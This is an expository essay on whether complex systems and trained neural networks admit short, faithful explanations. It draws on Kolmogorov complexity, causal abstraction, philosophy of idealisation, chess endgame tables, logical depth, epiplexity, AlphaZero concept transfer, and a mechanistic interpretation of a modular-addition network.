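In the early 1970s Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate the regularities in an object from its accidental detail. He published little about it. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) reconstructs the idea from short abstracts, other people's recollections and a photograph of his blackboard.

To describe a string x in two parts, one describes a finite set A that contains x, and then says which member of the set x is. Describing the set takes K(A) bits. If the set has |A| members, giving x's number in a list of them takes log₂|A| bits. The total is

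K(A) + log₂|A|.

This can't be noticeably less than K(x), because the two parts together make a program that prints x.

Suppose a biased coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. The number of heads could be anything from 0 to 1,000, so stating it takes about 10 bits. There are about 2^464 possible orders for 900 heads and 100 tails, so stating the order takes about another 464 bits. The table compares this description with three others. It assumes that 450 of the heads came in the first half and that the reader knows there were 1,000 tosses, and it ignores short fixed programs.

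| Set containing the record | Bits to describe the set | Bits to pick out the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records of 1,000 tosses | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All records with 900 heads | 10 | 464 | 474 |
| All records with 900 heads and these first 500 tosses | 244 | 230 | 474 |
| This record alone | 474 | 0 | 474 |

Almost no record with 900 heads can be described in much less than 474 bits. Describing the set first, in 10 bits, therefore doesn't make the total description shorter, but it puts everything worth knowing about the coin into those 10 bits. Most people would call "it came up heads 900 times out of 1,000" the explanation of the record, and someone betting on the next toss can ignore the other 464 bits.

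Kolmogorov's structure function shows how this division changes as the description of the set gets longer:

h(k) = min { log₂|A| : A contains x and K(A) ≤ k }.

For the coin record, the function falls from 1,000 to 464 by the time k reaches about 10. After that, each extra bit in the set's description lowers the function by only one bit, until it reaches zero when k is about 474. The curve bends where the description has covered the regularities in the record and starts to include accidental details.

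In 1988 Moshe Koppel called the position of this bend "sophistication". It is the length of the shortest description of the regularities that keeps the total within a few bits of the minimum. Koppel described it as the least amount of planning that must have gone into producing the string. For the coin record, it is at most about 10 bits.

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a similar measure, effective complexity, which uses a probability distribution instead of a set. The effective complexity of x is the complexity of the simplest distribution that makes x a typical outcome and whose complexity and entropy add up to a value close to K(x). For the litre of air, a few measured quantities fix the distribution, and the 8 × 10^23 bits are its entropy.

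Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) proved in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* that an incompressible string of n bits has an effective complexity of at most about log₂ n. For a million tosses of a fair coin, that limit is roughly 20 bits, although the Kolmogorov complexity is about a million bits. They also proved that some strings have an effective complexity nearly equal to their length, so a string's regularities can't always be stated briefly.

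What counts as a regularity also depends on the observer. *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019) points out that effective complexity varies with the distribution someone chooses to describe a thing. Ay and colleagues give the example of a scientist who has measured the temperature of a gas and accepts only distributions that agree with the measurement. This requirement can raise the effective complexity, because the temperature becomes something to explain. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* raises the practical objection that no program can compute sophistication, so nobody can measure it directly for a real system such as a neural network.

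### When a summary is faithful

A short summary may match everything that anyone has observed and still be wrong about how the system works. Causal abstraction is a stricter test of whether the summary correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the system. One can either change the detailed system, let it run and then summarise its state, or summarise the change and apply the simple law. The summary is faithful if both methods give the same answer for every change it is meant to cover.

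The detailed way to find the pressure of the gas at half its volume is to compress it with a piston at constant temperature, wait for the molecules to settle and measure it. Halving V in the formula is quicker and gives the same result, two atmospheres.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use this test to define when a simple algorithm is a faithful account of a neural network. In symbols, the condition is

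τ(M after change i) = M* after change ω(i).

M is the detailed system, M* is the simple one, τ turns a detailed state into a summary, and ω translates a change into the simple system's terms.

Geiger and colleagues show that three operations are enough to build any summary of this type: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable. The gas law ignores the chemical identity of each molecule and merges all the molecules' speeds into one temperature. They illustrate merging values with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson card. Saying that it pecked because the card was crimson is more precise but misleading, because it would have pecked at a scarlet card too. "Because the card was red" is a better explanation, even though it contains less information.

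Most summaries cannot match the detailed system exactly. Even the gas law fails for a few extremely unlikely states, such as one in which every molecule is moving parallel to the piston. Geiger and colleagues therefore also measure how far the two answers differ on average. In one of their examples, the detailed system adds two whole numbers, and the summary rounds numbers down to a multiple of ten. For 17 and 25, adding and then rounding gives 40, but rounding and then adding gives 10 + 20 = 30. The answers differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more. This is true of 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5.

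Faithfulness alone doesn't make an explanation useful. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable piece of computation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is trivially a faithful interpretation of itself. Such an interpretation leaves nothing out, like the table's last row.

### Tests and a loophole

Méloux and colleagues built small examples to show why observation is not enough. In one, a system doubles a number x to get m, then adds 3 to get its output. In a false explanation, the system triples x to get m, multiplies m by two-thirds, and adds 3. Both give the same output for every input, such as 9 for x = 3. But if an experimenter directly sets m to 6, the real system outputs 9, while the false explanation predicts 7.

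They compared more than 30 measures of whether an explanation is valid, using ten simulated systems that included the gas, a population of predators and prey, and a 1970s computer chip. Only measures based on causal abstraction reliably separated valid explanations from invalid ones. The measures that caught every planted error also disturbed the parts an explanation had left out, to check that those parts had no effect. About 30 experiments were usually enough, though the gas needed more because its measurements were noisier. If an explanation is wrong for only a small share p of inputs, finding the error takes on the order of 1/p experiments. An error that affects one input in a million could easily be missed, and a short summary is most likely to lose such rare cases.

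Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found a more serious problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To test an explanation, a researcher has to say which pattern of activity inside the network corresponds to each quantity in the explanation. The paper proves that if there is no limit on how complicated this correspondence can be, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm that solves a task counts as a faithful account of any network that solves it.

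The experiments went further than the theorem. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses between the names based on the order in which they appear. With a complicated enough translation, this algorithm perfectly matched language models whose weights were still random and which could not do the task at all, so the match evidently came from the translation.

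Two-part descriptions suggest a remedy, counting the translation as part of the explanation. A one-line law with a gigabyte of instructions for applying it then counts as a gigabyte long. In practice, researchers usually allow only linear translations, in which each quantity corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. With that restriction, Sutter and colleagues found a nearly perfect match only after training, and the match improved roughly as the model learned the task. But there is evidence that some networks store some information non-linearly, which the restriction would miss. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Their theorem also does not show that an elaborate translation fitted to some inputs would work on new ones.

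An explanation may also be faithful for some inputs and not for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, divide a network's inputs into those where a proposed interpretation holds and those where it fails, then look for what distinguishes the two groups. Finding that difference is like learning that the gas law fails at high density.

### Whether false models give understanding

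The gas law treats molecules as points that never attract one another. People who use the law know this is false. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an idealisation, and they disagree about how it can help anyone understand a real gas.

Michael Strevens argues in *Depth* (2008) that an idealisation marks a factor that makes no difference to the result being explained. A textbook derivation of how a gas's pressure depends on its volume, for example, may assume that molecules never collide with one another. They collide constantly, but the collisions don't affect the result. Strevens takes the false assumption as a way of stating this, which means the explanation, properly read, contains only truths.

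Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), gives falsehood a larger role. She thinks a model can provide understanding by drawing attention to features it shares with the real thing, even if the model as a whole is false and hard to replace with a true one. Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), argues that idealisations are everywhere in science because the world is complicated and people's minds are limited. In her view, science aims at understanding, and a false model that reveals a causal pattern may serve that aim better than a truer one.

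These views set different standards for explaining a loan decision. On Strevens's view, a bank may leave out 98 of 100 descriptors only if they made no difference to what the bank is explaining. On Elgin's or Potochnik's view, the bank might leave them out even if they made a small difference, as long as the explanation still served the applicant's purpose. Someone then has to decide whose purpose counts, because the bank's interests differ from the applicant's.

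Will Fleisher applies the idea to AI in *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI*. Critics of tools like LIME say that a simple model fitted to a network after the fact is only a rationalisation, because the network does not work that way. Fleisher replies that scientific models also misrepresent their subjects and still give genuine understanding. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects all simplified explanations, but it does not show that any particular tool simplifies in the right places.

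Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes a way to tell a successful idealisation from a deceptive distortion. Leading methods that score the importance of features fall short of this standard, as do explanations that identify what change would have reversed a decision. Sullivan suggests remedies for both. Physicists have spent more than a century finding out where the gas law breaks down, but few explanations of AI systems come with a comparable account of their limits.

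Sullivan had argued earlier, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), that when scientists use a network to learn about the world, their understanding is limited mostly by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models, rather than by the model's complexity. If doctors already have good evidence that the appearance of a mole indicates cancer, a network that diagnoses cancer from photographs can add to their understanding even if they can't follow its calculations. Critics accept this only for a weak sense of understanding. They say that to explain why a mole is dangerous, doctors would need to know what the network had picked up on. Sullivan's argument offers little help to someone who wants to understand the network itself, because it concerns networks used to study something else.

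### Knowledge that counts as detail

An obvious objection to the comparison with a gas is that gas molecules are disordered, so nearly all the detail about them can be left out, whereas training put the detail in a network's weights there because it improved performance. If most of that detail is knowledge, there may be no short statement of what matters.

The mathematics does not settle this. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* (Vereshchagin and Vitányi) proves that the structure function can have essentially any shape, including one with no early drop. But *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (Epstein, 2024) shows that strings without an early drop must contain a lot of information about which computer programs halt. No ordinary process is likely to produce that information.

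The weights of any real network probably have a short statement of their regularities, in this technical sense, but the statement may be worthless. "A list of a million seven-digit numbers" is a short and complete statement of the regularities in a patternless telephone directory. The numbers fall into the remainder, along with the order of the coin tosses, even though people own a directory only for the numbers. Epstein concludes that two-part descriptions are informative only if one restricts the sets they may use, as statisticians do when they choose among a limited family of models.

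Planetary motion is easier to summarize. Vereshchagin and Vitányi imagine a long series of observations of the planets, which one can describe with the law of gravity and a set of starting measurements. The law is short and accounts for most of the pattern in the observations. A network's knowledge may be more like the planets or more like the directory, depending on what it has learned, and a language model has surely learned some of each.

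Finzi and colleagues sharpen the objection with a measure they call epiplexity. It is the amount of information in the model that gives the shortest two-part description of some data when the observer has limited computing time. Shuffled pixels and randomly generated passwords have very little epiplexity because there is nothing in them to learn, but some simple systems have a lot. The Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that follow a few fixed rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could simply run the rules, but one with less has to learn about the shapes that appear on the grid, such as the "gliders" that travel across it, and how they interact.

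Seen this way, a language model is already the statement of regularities in a two-part description of its training text. The other part is the list of words that the model failed to predict. Although training has discarded much of the noise, the best statement of the regularities of human writing found so far is still gigabytes long. A one-page version would have to condense something that is already a summary.

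Some of the detail in the weights is arbitrary, and knowledge can be long without being hard to understand. Anyone who knows that a phone directory is in alphabetical order understands how it works and can look up any entry without memorizing the numbers. Hayek called this an explanation of the principle. It would be enough for a network that stored facts in an orderly way and used them one at a time, but not for one in which thousands of pieces of knowledge affected every answer together.

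### Whether networks share people's concepts

A long body of knowledge is easier to follow if it is made up of concepts the reader already has. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, gives a reason to expect that people and AI systems will share concepts. According to the hypothesis, most physical systems affect distant things only through a small amount of summary information, as a gas does through its temperature and pressure. Under the same hypothesis, these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same summaries.

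If the hypothesis is true, researchers could describe much of what a network has learned in existing words, and the description would be short because readers would already know what those words mean. If the hypothesis is false, researchers would first have to teach people the network's concepts.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, even on images and on text, were coming to represent the world in the same way. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), by Rishi Jha and colleagues, provides further support. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network uses to represent a piece of text. Jha and colleagues translated one network's embeddings into another's without using any examples of matching pairs, which should be impossible if the two networks arranged texts in unrelated ways.

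However, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Fabian Gröger and colleagues, 2026) found that common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when there is no real agreement. After a correction for this, most of the agreement about the overall arrangement of items disappeared, though the networks still tended to agree about which items were close neighbours.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that draw the same picture. Some had evolved over many generations as people chose images they found interesting, and their internal parts corresponded to recognisable features of the picture. Others learned to draw it by ordinary training and produced nearly identical output, but their internal parts were fragmented and entangled. Good performance therefore doesn't guarantee well-organised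 concepts inside a network, although training on one picture encourages them much less than training on millions.

Nearly all of this evidence compares networks with one another. Two networks trained on much the same text could share a concept that no human language has a word for, and a high similarity score would not reveal it. The hypothesis is also most plausible for the physical world, where distance and disorder wipe out detail, and less plausible for something like a telephone directory, where no similar process removes the digits.

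## Perfect chess from short programs

A chess endgame table covers every position with a few given pieces and records whether White can win with perfect play, and in how many moves. It looks much like a telephone directory, a very long list of entries with little visible pattern, but unlike a directory it has a short description.

Hurd (2005), in *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, explains that programs compute these tables by working backwards from checkmate. In outline:

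1. List every arrangement of the pieces and mark those in which Black is in checkmate.
2. Mark a position with White to move as a win in one if some move gives checkmate.
3. Mark a position with Black to move as lost in one if every move leads to a win in one for White.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for two moves, three moves and so on, until a round marks nothing new. White cannot force a win from the remaining positions.

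If a capture removes a piece, the program looks up the result in a smaller table.

The table for king and two bishops against king and knight has about 121 million positions at roughly one byte each, according to Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*. It would fill about 48,000 of von Neumann's printed pages. The program that generates it needs little more than the rules of chess and the four steps above. For comparison, van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, estimate that a program for searching the whole game of chess takes about 10,000 bytes, or four pages. If the table's generator is of similar length, the table's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about a ten-thousandth of its size. (This table records numbers of moves. One that picked at random among equally good moves would also have to contain the random choices,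 and could be far more complex.)

The same reasoning applies to the full game. Chess has roughly 10^50 legal positions, too many to store in a table, but the four-page program defines perfect play in all of them. No opponent, superintelligent or not, could play better. The program is useless in practice only because no computer could finish running it.

### Experts against the table

In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought a table for queen against rook to a computing conference in Toronto. It had about four million entries. Chess masters can normally win this ending with the queen against a human. Donald Michie, whom van Emden and Vellino quote, describes how Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, repeatedly failed to beat the table's defence. They then wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence, but neither the program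 nor Thompson could supply any. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* describes the grandmaster Walter Browne failing in the same way at a tournament in New Jersey.

The players could have had almost every kind of explanation. The table specifies the behaviour completely, and the four steps describe how it came about. Hurd built tables inside a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, so that each entry is guaranteed to be correct. But Berliner and Day wanted a reason for a particular move. "It delays defeat for as long as possible" is a true reason, but it is the same for every defensive move the table gives.

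John Roycroft, who edited the endgame magazine *EG*, spent much longer with one of Thompson's tables, the one for two bishops against a knight. In 1983 *EG* published Thompson's finding that the bishops win even against a formation named after the analysts Kling and Horwitz, where endgame books had taught that the knight's side could hold out. Roycroft worked through the ending with the table and described one winning line as a sequence of five phases. When Michie's group tested him, he had achieved what Michie and Hayes-Michie called "at least partial mastery", though he had not mastered the whole ending. He was only one person, but they considered him the world's foremost endgame scholar, so few others were likely to do better.

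They then turned to queen against two bishops, which they expected to be even harder. The longest win takes 71 moves. They sent one such win to 13 grandmasters and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be published. Michie and Hayes-Michie suspected that the problem's complexity had awed the others, though they may have had other reasons for not replying. Thompson later found a win of 262 moves with rook and knight against two knights.

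### The human window

Michie's idea of a human window, the range of programs that people can both understand and carry out, came from endings like these. Anyone can look up a move in a printed table, but the entry doesn't show why the move works. A person can understand a program that searches every line well enough to check that it is correct, but cannot carry out the search more than a few moves deep.

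Van Emden and Vellino describe two kinds of program in between. One replaces the table with rules that match types of position to moves. The other divides the ending into stages, each with a goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. Stages greatly reduce the search. If every position offers ten moves, looking 12 moves ahead means examining 10^12 lines, while four stages of three moves each require only 4 × 10^3, or 4,000 lines.

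For safety reasons, Michie wanted programmers to find out whether each task had a human window and, if so, to write software that stayed within it. In the 1970s the steel company Hoogovens automated a rolling mill and kept its operators on as supervisors. The operators could not understand what the computer was doing, so they were tempted to intervene when it was working properly. After they learned to hold back, they failed to intervene when they should have.

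For some tasks, the window may be empty. Michie and Hayes-Michie hoped that computers could invent the missing concepts and teach them to people. In a demonstration, they gave the program CIGOL two illegal positions in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other. The user rejected its first rule as too general. CIGOL then introduced a new relation that linked row 4 with row 5 and row 5 with row 6, and asked the user to name it. The user typed "adjacent". The method could produce a concept that people recognised, but this one was far simpler than any concept needed for a 71-move win.

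### Logical depth

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it does not register how much work separates a four-page program from the play it defines. Charles Bennett proposed a measure in 1988 that does. The logical depth of a string x is the computing time that a near-shortest program needs to print it:

depth(x) = min { running time of p : U(p) = x and length of p ≤ K(x) + s }.

The allowance s is a small number of bits. Without it, a program one bit too long but a million times faster would not count.

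A record of coin tosses is shallow because a program that contains the record is nearly the shortest that can produce it, and it prints the record quickly. A million alternating zeros and ones are also shallow. The full chess table is probably extremely deep, though nobody has ruled out a short program that finds perfect moves much faster than searching does. AlphaZero's weights are probably deep too. A modest program and a random seed determine them, but Finzi and colleagues say the computation took thousands of hours on specialised chips.

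Depth makes part of Michie's idea precise. If an object is deep, every complete description of it is either noticeably longer than the shortest one or slow to use. A person needs a description that is both short and quick to use, and a deep object may not have one. This applies only to descriptions that reproduce the object exactly. Roycroft's five phases helped him to win even though they do not reproduce the table.

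### What a limited observer has to learn

Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues introduced in January 2026, allows for approximate descriptions. The observer looks for a program P that assigns probabilities to the data X and runs within a time limit T. The best program minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

Epiplexity is the length of the best program, and the second term is the randomness that remains for this observer. Both depend on T.

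Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. At every step, a cell's new state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify a rule. They trained language models to predict a row's state after 48 steps. Under one rule, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly. Under another, they made no progress. Under a third, called rule 54, they improved slowly for as long as training continued, because the rule produces moving patterns that collide in partly predictable ways. All three rules are eight bits long, so a rule's length doesn't show how much an observer must learn about its results.

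More computing power sometimes makes the best description simpler. On rule 54, models that jumped straight to the final row learned more patterns as their computing budget grew. Above a certain budget, models that worked through the intermediate steps suddenly did better, and the best description became much shorter. Finzi and colleagues think these models had probably learned the rule itself. They consider such cases uncommon and expect that more computing power usually reveals more structure in natural data.

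The order of the data also matters. In another experiment, models were trained on records of chess games with either the moves or the final position first. Both versions contain the same amount of information by Kolmogorov's measure. Models given the final position first had to infer how the game might have reached it, and they acquired more structural information. They were later better at judging which side had the advantage in a position, but no better at chess puzzles.

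Epiplexity restores a version of the premise that capable systems are complex. A player with unlimited time needs only the rules of chess, while one with limited time seems to need a large stock of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, though nobody has proved that this stock must be large. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, Finzi and colleagues prove only that for some data, epiplexity grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length, which is about 30 for a billion bits. Their much larger figures for real data are estimates from trained networks, and a shorter program might do as well.

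The amount left to learn also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that a simulator of market crises can teach a model a lot, but the epiplexity of its output can fall sharply if the model receives the simulator's code. Chess players in effect already have the code for their game, because they know the rules, but they lack the time to run it.

### Understanding the training instead of the result

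AlphaZero's training is much easier to understand than its play. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, think this is true of neural networks in general. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand such code. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. They recommend focusing on the architecture (how the network's parts connect), the objective (the score that training tries to improve) and the learning rule (how training adjusts the weights).

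Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the trained weights have a compact description, because the world is full of unrelated facts. Balloons, for instance, are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and they are red in a famous song. A network that knows about balloons has to store all these facts. They contrast tic-tac-toe with Go. Three strategy rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, although 255,168 different games are possible. In Go, however many strategy rules a book contains, the ones it leaves out still matter.

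They also question the comparison with a gas. Atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry effects from early in life. The same could be true of a network's weights.

Go is a weaker example of incompressibility than facts about balloons, which do not follow from any short set of rules, even with unlimited computing time. A Go network trained by self-play has a short description, as AlphaZero does, so it resists compression only if the compressed version must also run quickly.

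Understanding the training does allow some predictions. AlphaZero's objective counted only wins, draws and losses, so one would expect it to sacrifice pieces whenever that improves the likely result. Because it learned by playing against itself, one would not expect it to set traps for a tired opponent. Engineers can also predict that the same method will work on a similar game with different rules. Lillicrap and Kording value this kind of understanding mainly because it helps people alter systems and build new ones.

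Knowing what a chess program was trained to do does not help anyone predict its next move or find a rare type of position in which it goes wrong. It supports only general predictions, and those hold only if training achieved its objective. An applicant who learns that a bank trained its network to predict repayment knows what the network is for, but not why it refused the loan. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may one day find an intermediate language for describing what trained networks do.

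### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Some of that language already exists for chess. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts correspond to patterns inside AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. The overlap may be smaller in the parts of a network that contribute most to its strength. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in its deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

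In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people do not already have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it would score about 61% against the weaker one.

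They treated a concept as a direction v in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations. For each position, Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and some that it had rated worse, and searched for a direction with

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

where z⁺ is the activity in the preferred continuation and z⁻ the activity in a worse one. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) Among the directions that met this condition, they chose one that used as little of the network's activity as possible.

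Two further tests removed most of the candidates. The first used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. A concept passed only if the student chose the same move as the finished version in less than 20% of the positions illustrating it, and then, after training on some of these positions, improved on others it had not seen. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second test compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters, and kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games captured it better. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set. The second test shows that a pattern is less typical of human games, which does not quite show that no human knows the idea.

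All four grandmasters had held world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

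| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because this mix of gains, ties and losses, with this average, implies at least 0.3 across concepts. Even so, luck is not a very likely explanation, since chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time if every puzzle counts as a separate trial.

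The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Schut and colleagues also trained the student network on random positions, as a control, and found that it learned less, but no grandmaster studied random positions between the two rounds. They acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, though they think players this experienced do so anyway. The new puzzles may also have been easier. The largest gain came from the player who had solved none at first, and whose score therefore could not have fallen.

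One puzzle shows what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The detour matters because the advanced pawn weakens the defence of Black's king. Several moves later, White can sacrifice the queen and stand better, but without the pawn's advance the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

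At least one decision that a world-class player missed has a reason that fits in a few sentences, and a chess program can check that reason by moving the pawn back. The concept behind the decision is harder to state. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what this puzzle has in common with another that illustrates the same concept, and that their descriptions may not fully capture the concept. The players might have picked up a feel for AlphaZero's style without being able to say why its moves work.

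The experiment is evidence that people can learn from some superhuman decisions. It cannot show how many, because the players saw only concepts that had passed a test of teachability. It therefore does not contradict Yampolskiy, who claims only that some decisions are beyond complete human understanding. It also cannot show what less expert people could learn, because all four players were in the top 0.004% of those ranked internationally. Most people who have to supervise an AI system will not know its subject that well.

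## A small network explained almost completely

Lillicrap and Kording allowed that someone might one day find a language for describing what trained networks do, and for one small network that language turned out to be trigonometry. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to do clock arithmetic with 113 hours. Its input is two whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the right answer is their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For example, 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind most language models, with about 227,000 weights. It scores each of the 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest score counts as its answer.

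Work of this kind is called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers study a network's weights and internal activity to try to learn how it computes its outputs.

### Adding by turning angles

Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm in the weights:

1. Turn each number n into an angle of 360° × kn/113, where k is a fixed whole number called a frequency, and store the angle's sine and cosine.
2. Combine the angles A and B of the two inputs with the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
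3. For each possible answer c, with angle C, compute cos(A + B − C). This is 1 if c is right and less than 1 otherwise.
4. Do this for the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and add up the results.

Take 50 + 80 at frequency 14. Since 14 × 50 = 700 leaves a remainder of 22 when divided by 113, the number 50 sits 22/113 of the way round the circle, at 70.1°. In the same way, 80 sits at 328.1°. The cosines are 0.341 and 0.849, and the sines are 0.940 and −0.528. The cosine of the sum is therefore

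0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786,

and the sine comes to 0.619. Only an angle of 38.2° has both values, and that is where 17 sits on this circle.

One circle would not separate the answers well. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that numbers close to the right answer on a circle also score highly. At frequency 14, the number 25 is only 3.2° away from 17. But each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order, so a wrong answer that scores highly on one circle usually scores poorly on another. The table counts all five frequencies equally, although the real network gives them somewhat different weights.

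| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer does better than 33, which ties with 1.

### The evidence for the algorithm

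The network gives 113 scores for each of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, which makes a table of about 1.4 million numbers. A sum of five cosine waves, with one fitted weight for each, accounts for 95% of the variation in that table.

Nanda and colleagues also altered the network, the kind of test that causal abstraction requires. Performance fell sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores. Removing everything except the five reduced the network's loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answers more probability, by 70%. Of the 512 units in the network's middle layer, 433 closely followed simple formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those units with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and changed no answers.

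The account is not completely faithful in Suzuki and Wang's sense, because it leaves out 5% of the variation in the scores and so doesn't give the exact probabilities. But every wave peaks at the right answer, so the account gets all 12,769 answers right. The part it leaves out seems to be mostly noise that makes the network slightly worse.

This network has a short explanation only because of how its training ended. The network saw 30% of the pairs, and in the first 1,400 passes through them it memorised the answers. An explanation at that stage would have had to list the answers one by one. Over the next 8,000 passes the trigonometric circuit grew, while performance on unseen pairs stayed poor. Then the memorised answers faded and performance on unseen pairs suddenly became almost perfect, an effect called grokking. The networks did not grok without weight decay (a pressure towards smaller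 weights) or something similar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes later work that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. That theory predicted two new effects, which experiments then confirmed.

### What the first account left out

Nanda and colleagues described the inputs and outputs of the 512-unit layer, but not how the units computed the outputs from the inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this computation for a closely related network.

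Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that some networks add by a different method, which they called the "pizza" algorithm to distinguish it from Nanda's "clock". A pizza network averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint of points at 20° and 60° lies in the direction of 40°, and doubling that gives 80°, the sum. The method works poorly when the two points are nearly opposite, because their midpoint is close to the centre and has hardly any direction.

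Yip and colleagues found that the units double the angle by together approximating the area under a curve, with each unit contributing one rectangle. Their work also explained why the scores of a supposed pizza network fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with 98% of the variation explained against 86%. Each unit also responds weakly to a second frequency, twice its main one, and this extra signal helps in just those cases where the pizza method is weak. Researchers had regarded these networks as well understood but had missed this second response. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different random starts, and in 100 of them every unit had the matching frequencies that their account requires. In another 27, fewer than ten units lacked them.

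*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn more general operations of the same kind, and argues that earlier interpretations of these networks were also incomplete. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) addresses why training produces these waves at all, which the first account had left open. Each unit starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and the starting values determine which frequency comes to dominate.

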